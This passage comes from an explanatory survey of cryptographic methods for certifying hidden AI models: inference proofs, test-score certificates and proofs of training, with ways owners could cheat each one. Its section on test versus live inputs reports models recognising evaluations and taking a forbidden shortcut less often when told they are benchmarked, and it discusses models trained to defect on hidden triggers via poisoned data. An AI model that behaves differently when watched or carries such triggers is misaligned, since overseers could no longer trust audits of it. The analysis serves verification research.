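Wang also suggests that an auditor who is short of time could check only the layers where errors would matter most. In GPT-2, the most sensitive half of the layers accounts for 65% of the model's estimated sensitivity to errors, compared with 54% for a random half. But an owner who can predict which layers will go unchecked can change them without being detected. Wang accepts that the full guarantee requires checking every layer.

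Solberg joins the layers by working backwards from the answer. In the sum-check example, the verifier ended with two claims, that the weights gave 131 and that the activations gave 64. The activations in A came from the previous layer, so the 64 becomes a claim about that layer's output, and another sum-check turns it into a claim about that layer's input. This continues back to the prompt, which the verifier already has.

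*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides the model more finely, into basic operations that each have their own proof. Provers can combine these operations to suit a new model design.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) certifies a language model's finished reply as a whole, so it does not need a separate proof for each token. The model writes one token at a time, and its choice at each position depends only on the tokens before it. The prover can therefore feed in the prompt and reply together and show that, at every position, the model would have chosen the next token. DeepProve does this for GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 3, using sum-checks and lookups, and a verifier can check a proof in 1 to 3.7 seconds.

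Many models choose tokens partly at random, which gives the owner another way to cheat. Suppose a model outputs C 90% of the time and D 10% of the time. An owner who wants to defect can run it until it outputs D, then prove that run. Solberg prevents this by having the verifier send a random number with the request. The system hashes that number together with the prompt and the weight commitment, and the result determines every random choice. The owner can still refuse requests until a number that produces D arrives, so Solberg advises clients to count refusals. A refusal can also be innocent, because Solberg's rounded model gives no answer when an intermediate value gets too large.

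The proof should also cover where the reply ends. According to Solberg, FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as valid, so a model that wrote "We accept if you deliver by Friday" could appear to have written "We accept". Solberg's system proves that the reply stopped where the model's own rules require.

### Removing the conversation

So far, the verifier has had to send random numbers after the prover fixes each value. Both sides must be online for every round, and the exchange convinces nobody else, because they could have agreed on the numbers beforehand.

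In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published a way to replace the verifier's random numbers. Whenever the verifier would send one, the prover instead hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result. In the matrix example, r would come from a hash of A, B and C (or of commitments to them). The prover can no longer cheat by replacing 43 and 50 with 53 and 49, because changing C also changes r. Anyone can recompute the hashes, so the proof becomes an ordinary file that a program could attach to a message and a court could check years later.

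The prover has to hash every relevant value. If a programmer leaves C out of the hash, r no longer depends on C, so the owner can calculate r first and then choose a false C to fit it.

An owner can also make any number of attempts in private. If each false C had a one in 2.1 billion chance of passing, the owner would need about two billion attempts, which a single graphics card could easily make. This is another reason to draw random numbers from a much larger set. Solberg puts the chance of success in his system at 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt. After 2⁶⁰ attempts, or about a billion billion, an owner would have at most about a one in nine trillion chance of having succeeded.

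In 2025, cryptographers found that some proof systems of this family would accept false statements about programs that could compute the Fiat–Shamir hash themselves. The usual fix is to use a hash too complicated for the program to compute.

### The model in the proof and the model that answers

A proof covers the rounded model. If the owner serves the floating-point original, the proof doesn't cover its replies, which can differ from the rounded model's.

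Yoon and colleagues measured how rounding affected the perplexity of nine language models, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. Rounding the weights to 8 bits raised perplexity by no more than about 20%. Rounding the activations to 8 bits raised it more than tenfold for most models, and most needed at least 12 or 14 bits to get close to their original performance.

Lookup tables degraded the models more. The results table gives each model's perplexity relative to that of a version with 16-bit weights and activations but exact functions, so 1 means no loss.

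| Model | All functions in 16-bit tables | The same, but a 24-bit table for RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 1,127 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,497 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 131 | 1.001 |

RMSNorm rescales a row of activations to a standard size, which requires dividing one by a square root. At one point in Qwen2.5-7B, the inputs to this function ranged from 0 to 65,461. A 16-bit lookup table has 65,536 entries, so neighbouring entries were about 1 apart, and 66% of the inputs rounded to 0. With 24 bits, the entries were 0.0039 apart and none of the sampled inputs rounded to 0. The larger table takes 64 MiB instead of 256 KiB, so Yoon and colleagues recommend it only for RMSNorm.

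This problem did not appear in tests of smaller models. Three versions of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-3B lost almost nothing with 16-bit tables, and Wang reports no measurable loss from them in NanoZK, where the largest model tested had 1.1 billion weights. Even the repaired figures may be optimistic, because Yoon and colleagues left some steps, including the calculation of attention scores, in floating point.

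Solberg's model uses whole numbers throughout. On ordinary text, its most likely next token matched that of the original Qwen2.5-32B at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. Two rounded Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Solberg's matrix products take 8-bit activations, which gave Yoon and colleagues poor results. But Yoon and colleagues fixed the scales in advance, while Solberg chooses a new scale for each row as the model runs.

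The rounded model is therefore about as capable as the original, but it often chooses different words. If each token independently matched 86.3% of the time, only about 5% of 20-token replies would be identical. A bank that has studied the original for a year can't assume that everything it learned applies to the rounded copy. In the one-bit game, a model that very slightly prefers C to D could output C in one version and D in the other.

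Solberg proposes serving the rounded model itself, so that the proof covers the model in use and users accept a small loss of quality. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, aims to prove replies from ordinary floating-point servers without changing how they run. In tests on five models, Song's checks rejected none of about 3.8 million honest pieces of calculation. However, such checks have to tolerate rounding differences, and an owner could use that tolerance to make small changes, which would matter most when two answers are nearly tied. Song also says that one version of the system still lacks a proof that it hides the weights.

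### What the verifier still has to trust

Every system here relies on unproven assumptions. One is that nobody can find two model files with the same hash, because an owner who did could commit to one model and prove things about the other. The Fiat–Shamir method also assumes that the hash function's outputs are as unpredictable as a verifier's random choices.

Some provers based on spot checks have set the number of checks using a conjecture about how reliably each check catches a cheat. zkSecurity (2026) reports that a series of papers has disproved this conjecture, so provers that relied on it may need more checks and longer proofs. Solberg's figure of 2⁻¹⁰³ uses only proven limits.

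Other systems rely on the difficulty of problems that a large quantum computer could solve. NanoZK, for example, would be insecure if someone could calculate discrete logarithms, the missing exponents that also protect the seller's hidden price. A proof checked before such computers existed would still be good evidence, but a new one would not.

Lattices are grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers use hard problems about them to build systems that should resist quantum computers. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices, whose grids follow a repeating pattern. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the algorithm doesn't break the main US lattice standards, but the group expects the attack to improve. The algorithm matters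 for proof systems built on structured lattices, such as LaBRADOR, but not for the model provers described here.

| System | Security depends on | Could a large quantum computer forge proofs? | Do the lattice results matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable and FlashProve | Hash functions | No known way | No |
| NanoZK | Discrete logarithms | Yes | No |
| zkLLM and Jolt Atlas | Elliptic-curve pairings | Yes | No |
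| LaBRADOR | Structured lattices | Designers meant it to resist this | Possibly, depending on its settings |

The verifier also needs a trustworthy source for everything outside the weights, including the lookup tables and the scales. An owner who could write the SiLU table could change the model's behaviour without changing any committed weight. Solberg therefore says that a public registry should publish a hash of these constants when the model is released, and that the company running the model must never supply it. For an open model, anyone can recompute the hash.

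Finally, the code has to implement the protocol correctly. Anthropic's researchers used Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound and hides the weights, but they checked the programs that carry it out only by testing. Published code can also lag behind the published design. Benno and colleagues, who are building a competing system, say that DeepProve's latest open-source version lacks a check that the model read the right entries from its stored tables. A model turns each token of the prompt into numbers by reading from such a table, so without the check an owner could run the model on a different prompt from the one in the proof.

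## Proving a measured property on test data

An inference proof covers a single answer. An owner can certify a hidden model's score by proving its answers to a whole set of test inputs, then proving that the score was calculated correctly from those answers. Most certificates so far are of this kind. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) examined nine published schemes for certifying hidden models, seven of which certify either accuracy or fairness between groups.

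Accuracy certificates use the error rate. For n test inputs x with correct answers y,

error rate = (number of inputs where f_W(x) ≠ y) / n,

where f_W(x) is the hidden model's answer. The owner proves that this is at most a public threshold t. A model that gets 80 of 1,000 questions wrong has an error rate of 0.08 and passes if t is 0.1.

Fairness certificates often use demographic parity, which compares how often two groups receive a favourable decision:

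parity gap = | approvals in group 0 / n₀ − approvals in group 1 / n₁ |,

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the groups. If a bank's model approves 300 of 500 men and 240 of 500 women, the gap is 0.6 − 0.48 = 0.12. The formula doesn't ask whether any decision was right, so a bank that tossed a coin for each applicant would have a gap close to zero.

The same approach works for anything an auditor can calculate from a model's answers. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) certifies calibration, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Without this check, a company could artificially lower its model's reported confidence as an excuse for turning customers away.

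### From decision trees to any model

The first such proofs were for decision trees, which reach an answer by applying a series of tests to an input, such as whether an applicant earns more than £20,000. In 2020, Jiaheng Zhang and colleagues published zkDT and used it to prove the accuracy of a tree with 1,029 nodes and 23 levels on 5,000 inputs. Following each input separately would take up to 115,000 checks, but many inputs pass through the same nodes, so zkDT checks all the visited nodes together. According to Peng and colleagues, the proof took 250 seconds to produce and 15.6 seconds to check.

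Neural networks were harder. zkCNN, a 2021 system, took 88 seconds to prove one answer from an image network with 15 million weights, and an extension could prove the network's accuracy on 20 images. Artemis, from 2024, addressed the step of proving that the weights in the calculation match the commitment. For a large model, this step can take more computation than the rest of the proof.

Each of these systems suited particular kinds of model or proof. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that accepts any model in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks. The provider runs the model on a public dataset, proves that the model produced each answer, and publishes the proofs with a hash of the weights. A user who later doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that weights with the same hash produced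 it.

The provider also has to choose how much to publish. If it releases every answer with its proof, outsiders can calculate scores that the provider didn't advertise. For example, they might find that a face recognition model with good overall accuracy does much worse on some groups of people. But a competitor could also use the answers to train a copy. Alternatively, the provider can add one more proof that checks all the others and reveals only the final score. This is simple for multiple-choice questions, but if the test asks the model to write code, the last proof would also have to cover running the code.

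South and colleagues demonstrated the tool on models ranging from simple regressions, which took 0.1 seconds per answer, to a language model with 250,000 weights, which took 46 minutes per token.

### What a score establishes

A valid certificate proves that the committed weights reach the stated score on the stated inputs, but nothing about their performance on other inputs. South and colleagues concede that it is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

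*FairZK* (2025) raises the same problem for fairness, since a model with a small parity gap on one dataset may have a large one elsewhere. It therefore calculates a fairness score from the weights and some aggregated information, without running the model on individual cases. *FairZK* acknowledges that only a trivial model, such as one that always gives the same answer, could be fair on every possible input. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) certifies that a model's performance will carry over from its training data to new inputs. That guarantee assumes that someone has authenticated the training data.

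A score is least reliable when the owner knows the test set before finishing the model, because the owner can tailor the model to it. Luck and colleagues showed that a model whose owner knew the test set beforehand could score under 30% on new examples of the same kind, even though the proof was valid and its certified test accuracy of over 99% was correct.

Six of the nine schemes examined were at least partly exposed to this problem. The published descriptions of three of these don't make clear when the owner sees the test data, but they suggest using public datasets, which any owner can read in advance.

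South and colleagues suggest that a company or regulator could keep a benchmark off the internet so that nobody trains on it. This works only once for each model owner, because the owner normally has to see the questions to prove a score.

### Commit, then sample, then prove

Luck and colleagues' remedy is mostly a matter of order:

1. The owner commits to the model and sends the auditor the commitment.
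2. The auditor draws n test inputs at random from the kind of input the certificate is meant to cover, and sends them to the owner.
3. The owner proves that the committed model passes on those inputs.

The commitment fixes the weights before the owner sees the test inputs, so the model can't depend on those inputs. The auditor doesn't need to know how the owner made the model.

In a 2022 design by Daniel Kang and colleagues, the model's owner commits to the model, the client commits to the test set, and both pay a deposit. The client reveals the test set only after both have committed. If the owner can't prove the promised accuracy, the owner loses the deposit. Otherwise, the client pays for the service. Committing to the test set stops the client from choosing harder questions later.

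Even a random sample can make a model look better or worse than it is. If the auditor draws n inputs independently, then by Hoeffding's inequality (1963) the probability that the sample's error rate differs from the true error rate by δ or more is at most 2e^(−2nδ²).

| Sample size n | Margin δ | 2nδ² | Limit on the chance of a misleading sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 8 | 0.0007 |
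| 10,000 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 8 | 0.0007 |

To get the limit below 0.001, 2nδ² has to be at least 7.6, so n must be at least 3.8/δ². Halving the margin δ therefore takes four times as many tests.

Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t = 5% and tests the model on 10,000 inputs, with a margin of δ = 2 percentage points. If the pass mark were exactly 5%, a model with a true error rate of 5% would fail about half the time by chance. The auditor therefore sets the pass mark at t + δ, or 7%. A model that meets the 5% standard fails with probability below 0.001, and a model with a true error rate above t + 2δ, or 9%, passes with probability below 0.001. Models between 5% and 9% may pass or fail, so the certificate guarantees only that the error rate is at most 9%.

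Luck and colleagues prove a general theorem that covers this case. Suppose the test on the sample fails any given good model with probability at most a and passes any given bad model with probability at most b. Then an honest owner of a good model fails to get the certificate with probability at most a. The owner of a bad model gets it with probability at most b plus a negligible chance of cheating the cryptography, however they made the model. The theorem works with any sound proof system and any secure commitment, so designers of several of the exposed schemes could adopt it without changing their cryptography.

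The number of possible inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so ten thousand tests are enough whether the model can receive a thousand different messages or 10^5000. This is the main advantage of sampling over a proof that covers every input. The drawback is that the guarantee covers only how often the model fails, so it can't rule out failure entirely.

Demographic parity needs larger samples because the auditor has to estimate two rates. The pass mark becomes t + 2δ, the guarantee becomes t + 4δ, and the limit on the chance of error becomes 4·exp(−2mδ²), where m is the size of the smaller group. If 1,000 of 10,000 applicants belong to a minority and δ is 0.02, the limit is 1.8, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To get it below 0.001, the auditor needs about 10,400 people from the minority, which means about 104,000 applicants if they are sampled at random from the whole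 population.

An auditor also needs new data for every audit, because an owner who has seen one sample can prepare the next model for it. Luck and colleagues mention that the parties could instead use further cryptography to hide the test inputs from the owner during the audit, or the auditor could keep checking the model on its real users' data.

### Rare defections

In the one-bit game, a single inference proof is enough to prove what a program does when it meets a certified opponent. Suppose instead the program reads a long negotiation before it outputs C or D. The owner commits to the model, the auditor draws 10,000 negotiations with certified partners, and the owner proves that the model output C in every one. The model might still defect in other negotiations, and the remaining question is how often.

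If a model defects in a fraction p of negotiations, the chance that n random negotiations contain no defection is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 0.05 when n is 3/p. So if n tests produce no defection, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, meaning that a model with a higher rate would have passed less than 5% of the time.

Ten thousand clean negotiations therefore limit the rate to about 3 in 10,000. A perfect score on zkCNN's 20 images would only limit the error rate to about 15%. To rule out one defection in a million, the auditor needs about three million tests, and at one second per proof these would take 35 days on one machine. If the model defects once in the sample, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. (Hoeffding's inequality is a poor tool here. It would ask for about 1.8 trillion tests, because it allows for the much larger random variation of a model that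 fails about half the time.)

How low a certified model's defection rate p must be depends on the payoffs. A player who cooperates with the model gets 3 if the model cooperates and 0 if it defects, for an average of 3(1 − p). This is more than the 1 from mutual defection whenever p is below two thirds. But if the player lost 1,000,000 when the model defected, cooperating would be worthwhile only if p were below about two in a million, and the player would want about 1.5 million tests with no defections.

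Far fewer tests may be enough to deter an owner from cheating deliberately. Suppose an owner builds a model that defects in a fraction p of negotiations, the auditor runs just one test, and a model that fails it never gets a certificate. With probability 1 − p the model passes and earns 3 + 2p on average against reciprocators, because it gets 5 when it defects and 3 otherwise. With probability p it fails and gets 1. The average is

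(1 − p)(3 + 2p) + p = 3 − 2p²,

which is less than the 3 the owner would get from an honest model. One test is enough because a failure costs the owner 2 in every game, and that outweighs the small gain from occasional defection. If the reward for exploiting a cooperator is T instead of 5, the auditor needs (T − 3)/2 tests, which is 49 for a reward of 100 and about 500,000 for a reward of a million.

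That calculation assumes the owner gets only one attempt. A model that defects once in a million negotiations has a 5% chance of passing three million tests. An owner who can commit again and ask for a new sample will therefore get a certificate after about 20 attempts on average, and the test won't deter them if attempts are free. An auditor should publish the number of attempts or charge for each one, as Kang and colleagues' deposits do.

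Deterrence also works only on owners who know what their models do. If an owner trains a model in good faith and it has a rare flaw, the risk to the owner's partners depends solely on how often the flaw occurs, and only the larger samples can limit that risk.

### Test inputs and live inputs

These guarantees cover the kind of input the auditor samples. In the one-bit game, the test input is exactly what the program receives in play, so the model can't treat the two differently. But a long conversation contains many clues about where it came from, which a model could use to behave differently in tests than in real use.

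Committing to the model before the auditor draws the sample prevents the owner from fitting the model to the sample, but the model can still respond differently to conversations that look like tests.

Current models are fairly good at telling evaluations from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations and which came from real use. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Within each company's closed models, the newest did best. The study did not measure whether models think about this distinction unprompted.

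Models may also notice that they are being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activations of all six models it studied differed between test prompts and real ones.

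The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked that they were being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

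Newer models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in an environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from one environment and an unusually blunt hint.

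Even so, the example shows how a sound certificate could mislead. If an auditor tested Fable 5.2 on 10,000 runs that all contained that line, with a margin of 2 points and a pass mark of 9%, the model would almost certainly pass. The certificate would then guarantee a shortcut rate of at most 11%, even though the rate without the line was 34%.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the company's own tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal state linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An auditor needs exactly that number to turn a test score into a prediction about live use.

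A large test can catch a model that usually recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model cooperates whenever it recognises a test, defects otherwise, and recognises tests 99.9% of the time. It would defect about ten times in 10,000 test negotiations, so an auditor who allows no defections would almost certainly catch it. A more cautious model, which defects only when a conversation contains something absent from every test, such as a reference number for a real payment, is much more dangerous because it will pass any number of tests.

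An owner who knows about such a feature may be able to put it into live conversations, because the owner usually writes the model's standing instructions. The owner could then trigger at will a defection that random sampling would find once in a trillion conversations. If both players can do this, both have undetectable deviations, and by Duclaux and colleagues' theorem mutual defection is again the only equilibrium outcome. The auditor can prevent this particular deviation by requiring the owner to commit to the standing instructions along with the weights.

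Researchers with access to a model's internals can also try to adjust its activations so that it behaves during tests as it does with real users. Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to behave differently when it detected a test. An auditor who sees only a commitment can't adjust the model's activations.

The auditor can instead test the model on real customer queries. OATH, a 2024 fairness system that Luck and colleagues also examined, involves the model's customers in the audit. The auditor receives commitments to their queries and the model's decisions, and can later have the owner prove that the decisions were fair and came from the certified model. Any live query may become part of the test, so test queries can't be distinguished from live ones.

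An owner usually keeps a record of its model's negotiations, so it already knows last month's negotiations when it commits to next month's model. The auditor therefore has to test the model on negotiations that take place after the commitment. Until enough of them accumulate, the model's partners have to deal with it without a certificate, and a partner who loses 1,000,000 in the first week because the model defects gets nothing back when the audit detects the defection.

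## Proving how a model was trained

A model that defects only when it sees the reference number of a real payment can pass any number of tests, but models seldom pick up such a rule by accident. Usually somebody trains it in, so the training data contains examples of it. If the owner could prove that the hidden weights came from a training run with no such examples, a partner would have evidence against such a rule that test negotiations can't provide. The partner could also have this proof on the day training ends, without waiting for live negotiations.

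*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) similarly argues that if developers can prove facts about their training data, regulators can enforce a wider set of rules than they could by querying finished models.

Provenance also identifies a group of models with a common origin rather than a single model, so a partner could accept next month's version of a model without checking a new weight hash. But as in the one-bit game, one procedure can produce both cooperators and defectors, so the proof is useful only to the extent that people know about the models the procedure produces.

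### Replaying the training inside the proof

The most direct method is to prove every step of training. In each step, the computer runs the model on a few examples (the forward pass), works out how much each weight contributed to the errors (the backward pass), and adjusts the weights.

Suppose a model has a single weight, 3, which multiplies its input. For an input of 2 it outputs 6, but the training data gives 10 as the correct answer. The squared error is 16, and its slope with respect to the weight is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 3 + 0.05 × 16 = 3.8, and the output rises to 7.6. The calculation uses only addition and multiplication, so the owner can commit to the old weight, the example and the new weight, and prove that the new weight follows from the old weight and the example. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step committed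 to, so the proofs together connect the starting weights to the final ones.

The awkward part is ReLU, the function max(0, z), which many networks apply between layers. In the backward pass, it also blocks the error signal wherever z is negative. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, handle both directions at once. For each z, the owner commits to its size and to a sign, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is negative, and proves three equations:

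- z = size × (2 × sign − 1)
- output = size × sign
- signal passed back = signal received × sign

If z is −5, the size is 5 and the sign is 0, so the output is 0 and no signal passes back.

Because these commitments fix the values on both sides of every ReLU, the proof no longer has to follow the order of the training. zkDL stacks matching calculations from different layers and steps and proves them together. Sun and colleagues tested it on an eight-layer network with about 10 million weights that classified small photographs, using 64 photographs per step. Proving the calculations in order took 49 seconds per step. Stacking the layers within each step cut this to 6.2 seconds, and stacking 16 or more steps cut it to about 0.85 seconds. At that speed, one pass through 50,000 photographs takes about 11 minutes to prove, and a hundred passes take more than 18 hours.

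Training takes longer to prove for other kinds of network. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) reports that the Kaizen system needs 882 seconds to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image network of about the same size. Part of the reason is that such networks use each weight many times per image. Another system, which proves that training limited how much any one example could affect the model, took 100 hours for a model with only 41,000 weights.

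Researchers have so far proved only small pieces of training for language models. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system, since renamed VeriLoRA, for proving a kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute. The owner freezes the original weights, trains two thin tables, and adds their product to a large table of original weights. A table with 4,096 rows and columns holds 16.8 million numbers, while two thin tables with 4,096 rows and 8 columns hold 65,536 in total.

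On OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, proving one fine-tuning step on one example took 249 seconds. Making the commitments took another 554 seconds, and checking the proof took under 4 seconds. At that rate, proving fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, one at a time, would take about nine days on one graphics card, including the commitments.

VeriLoRA's proof starts from the frozen weights, so it doesn't cover where they came from. But if they belong to a published model, a partner learns that the hidden model is that model plus some training on committed data. People may already know a good deal about how the published model behaves.

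### Asking questions about the data later

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that lets auditors use such a record to answer questions nobody thought of during training. The provider commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Later, an auditor can name any function of the data or the weights, and the provider returns the result with a proof that it is correct.

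An auditor might ask whether a certain document was in the data. The owner can prove that it wasn't by sorting the hashes of all the training documents and committing to the sorted list. If 31 and 58 are neighbours on the list, a document whose hash is 44 can't be on it. The owner can prove in zero knowledge that two such neighbours exist without showing them.

A zero-knowledge proof could make public test sets more useful by showing that the questions were not in a model's training data. But a proof that compares hashes rules out only exact copies, so an owner who changed one comma in each question before training on them could truthfully prove that the originals were absent.

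### Proving the result instead of the run

Replaying the run takes more computation with every training step. Liang and colleagues avoid this by leaving the training steps out of the proof and certifying only the finished model. The auditor chooses an objective (a formula that scores the model) and a range of acceptable scores. As in a sound test-score certificate, the owner first commits to the weights, then the auditor picks text sequences, and the owner proves the model's score on them.

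The usual training objective is to minimise a loss. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, 0.25 gives 1.39, and a probability of 1 gives 0.

Liang and colleagues report that proving takes 15.7 seconds for a 512-token sequence on a model with 125 million weights and 130.6 seconds on one with 13 billion. The larger model has 104 times as many weights but takes only 8.3 times as long. Checking the proof takes under half a second. The owner also has to commit to the weights once for each version, which takes roughly two minutes per billion weights, or about half an hour for the largest model.

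These times are estimates, not measurements of complete audits. Liang and colleagues timed each kind of operation on made-up numbers in tables of the right size, estimated some of the times from fitted curves, and added everything up.

The proof shows little about how the model was trained, despite the system's name. Any model that reaches the required loss passes, as with a test score. A company could steal a rival's weights, commit to them and get the certificate without training anything. Liang and colleagues themselves warn against treating it as a guarantee of provenance.

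Still, training does affect the loss. Liang and colleagues cite experiments in which extra training on biomedical text lowered the loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, which raised the typical probability of the correct next token from about 27% to 37%. Extra training can also raise the loss on the kind of text the model originally learned from, in one case from 1.19 to 1.63. An owner who claims to have specialised a model should be able to show the lower loss on specialist text, but a larger model might reach 0.99 without special training.

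An auditor can also measure the model's loss on a single passage, such as an unpublished chapter. An unusually low loss suggests that the model memorised the passage. A normal loss is weaker evidence that the passage was not in the training data, because models don't memorise everything, and the owner might have trained the model further to hide the memorisation.

### Sampling a whole pre-training run

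Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies how governments could check one another's large training runs. According to a later paper, Baker and colleagues estimate the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the cost of the training. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

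That later paper argues that the overhead could be 2 to 10%. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), propose that the owner record the whole run and prove only the parts that an auditor picks:

1. Before training, the owner publishes commitments to the dataset, the starting weights and a detailed specification of the training, which stays secret.
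2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The owner trains on them for one step and proves that this step followed the specification.
3. During training, the chips hash six intermediate tables per layer at every step, and the owner publishes the hashes in a chain. Devices on the cables between machines hash the traffic separately.
4. The auditor picks a step and a table. The owner reruns that step from stored weights and proves that randomly chosen entries are correct.

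Without the devices on the cables, an owner could invent a consistent record of a training run that never happened. These devices capture only traffic between machines, not traffic between chips in the same machine.

In the last step, the auditor would pick 4,605 entries. If at least 1% of a table's entries are wrong, the chance that all 4,605 are correct is at most 0.99^4605, or about 10⁻²⁰. The auditor checks entries one by one because Freivalds' method relies on exact arithmetic. With floating-point numbers, the two sides of its equation would round differently, and the auditor would reject honest work. Checking single entries also lets the proof cover the calculation the chips performed, rather than a whole-number version of it.

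Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the owner's costs for a run the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on a $100 million budget.

| Cost | Share of the budget |
|---|---|
| Making the chips repeat every calculation exactly | 1.6–8.2% |
| Hashing the intermediate tables | 0.5–1.5% |
| Proving what the auditor picks | about 0.33% |
| Storing recent weights | under 0.1% |

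Most of the saving over the earlier estimate comes from proving far less of the training run. Even with sampled entries, proving one complete step would take 1,024 graphics processors about seven hours and cost about $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps in a run would cost $1.4 billion, fourteen times the training budget. The plan instead covers ten complete steps and 10,600 smaller pieces, for about $326,000.

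This leaves a gap that an owner could exploit. Suppose the owner trains a defector elsewhere, swaps in its weights at step 60,000, and then continues training correctly. Only one step in the record is false. If the auditor picks 10,610 steps at random, the chance of including step 60,000 is about one in ten, and most of the checks cover a single operation, so they could miss the swap even at that step. Sampling works much better against cheating that has to continue for a long time. If an owner secretly trains on twice the declared data, half the steps have false inputs, and seven input checks would catch this with 99% probability.

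The main cost figure comes from measurements of a model with 7 billion weights on eight processors, and the other figures are estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working proof of concept in about 36 months if researchers make progress on thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which nobody has yet done in zero knowledge for a full language model in floating-point arithmetic. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

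The proposal also covers only pre-training, and only for models that use all their weights on every token. It doesn't yet extend to reinforcement learning, which developers use after pre-training to shape how a model acts, so an owner could prove that pre-training was done properly and then train the model to defect. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) treats proof of training as one step in a longer series of proofs. If the proof of what happened after pre-training is missing, that gap matters more to a partner than almost anything the earlier proofs establish.

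### A record that relies on a sealed program

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a design that needs less computation and already runs on models with 2 billion weights. A program on the trainer's own machines takes a fingerprint of the weights and the data at every step. It also reruns about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, and compares the results. This made training take at most 1.19 times as long. Anyone with the resulting record can check whether a given piece of text was in the training data.

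To get this speed, Liu and Sharma replace the zero-knowledge proof with an assumption. They scramble the code of the program that signs the record, and assume that the trainer can't copy, imitate or alter it. A trainer who could would be able to sign a record of any training run at all.

The detection rate again depends on how many steps the owner spreads the cheating across. Rerunning 1% of steps has about a 92% chance of catching at least one of 250 false steps, but only a 1% chance of catching a single false step. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of any attack large enough to matter, but in those tests the false data was spread evenly over the run.

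### Who chooses the data

Even a perfect proof of training leaves the owner free to choose the training data. An owner who wants a model that defects on a payment reference can write a few hundred negotiations in which a model does that, add them to the dataset, commit to it and train correctly. The proof will be valid. Liang and colleagues' method leaves the training data out of the proof, so it can't detect this either. Luck and colleagues found that owners can defeat audits by engineering the data and training on it honestly.

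An auditor could ask for a proof about what the training data contains. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on a random sample and proving that it flags no more than a set share. This works when the unwanted content is common, such as when 5% of a dataset is pornography. But a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, which Liu and Sharma cite, found that the number of bad documents needed to corrupt a language model stays nearly constant as models grow. If 250 documents in a billion are bad, a random sample of 10,000 has a 0.25% chance of including even one. The owner can also read the public classifier and write bad documents that it won't flag.

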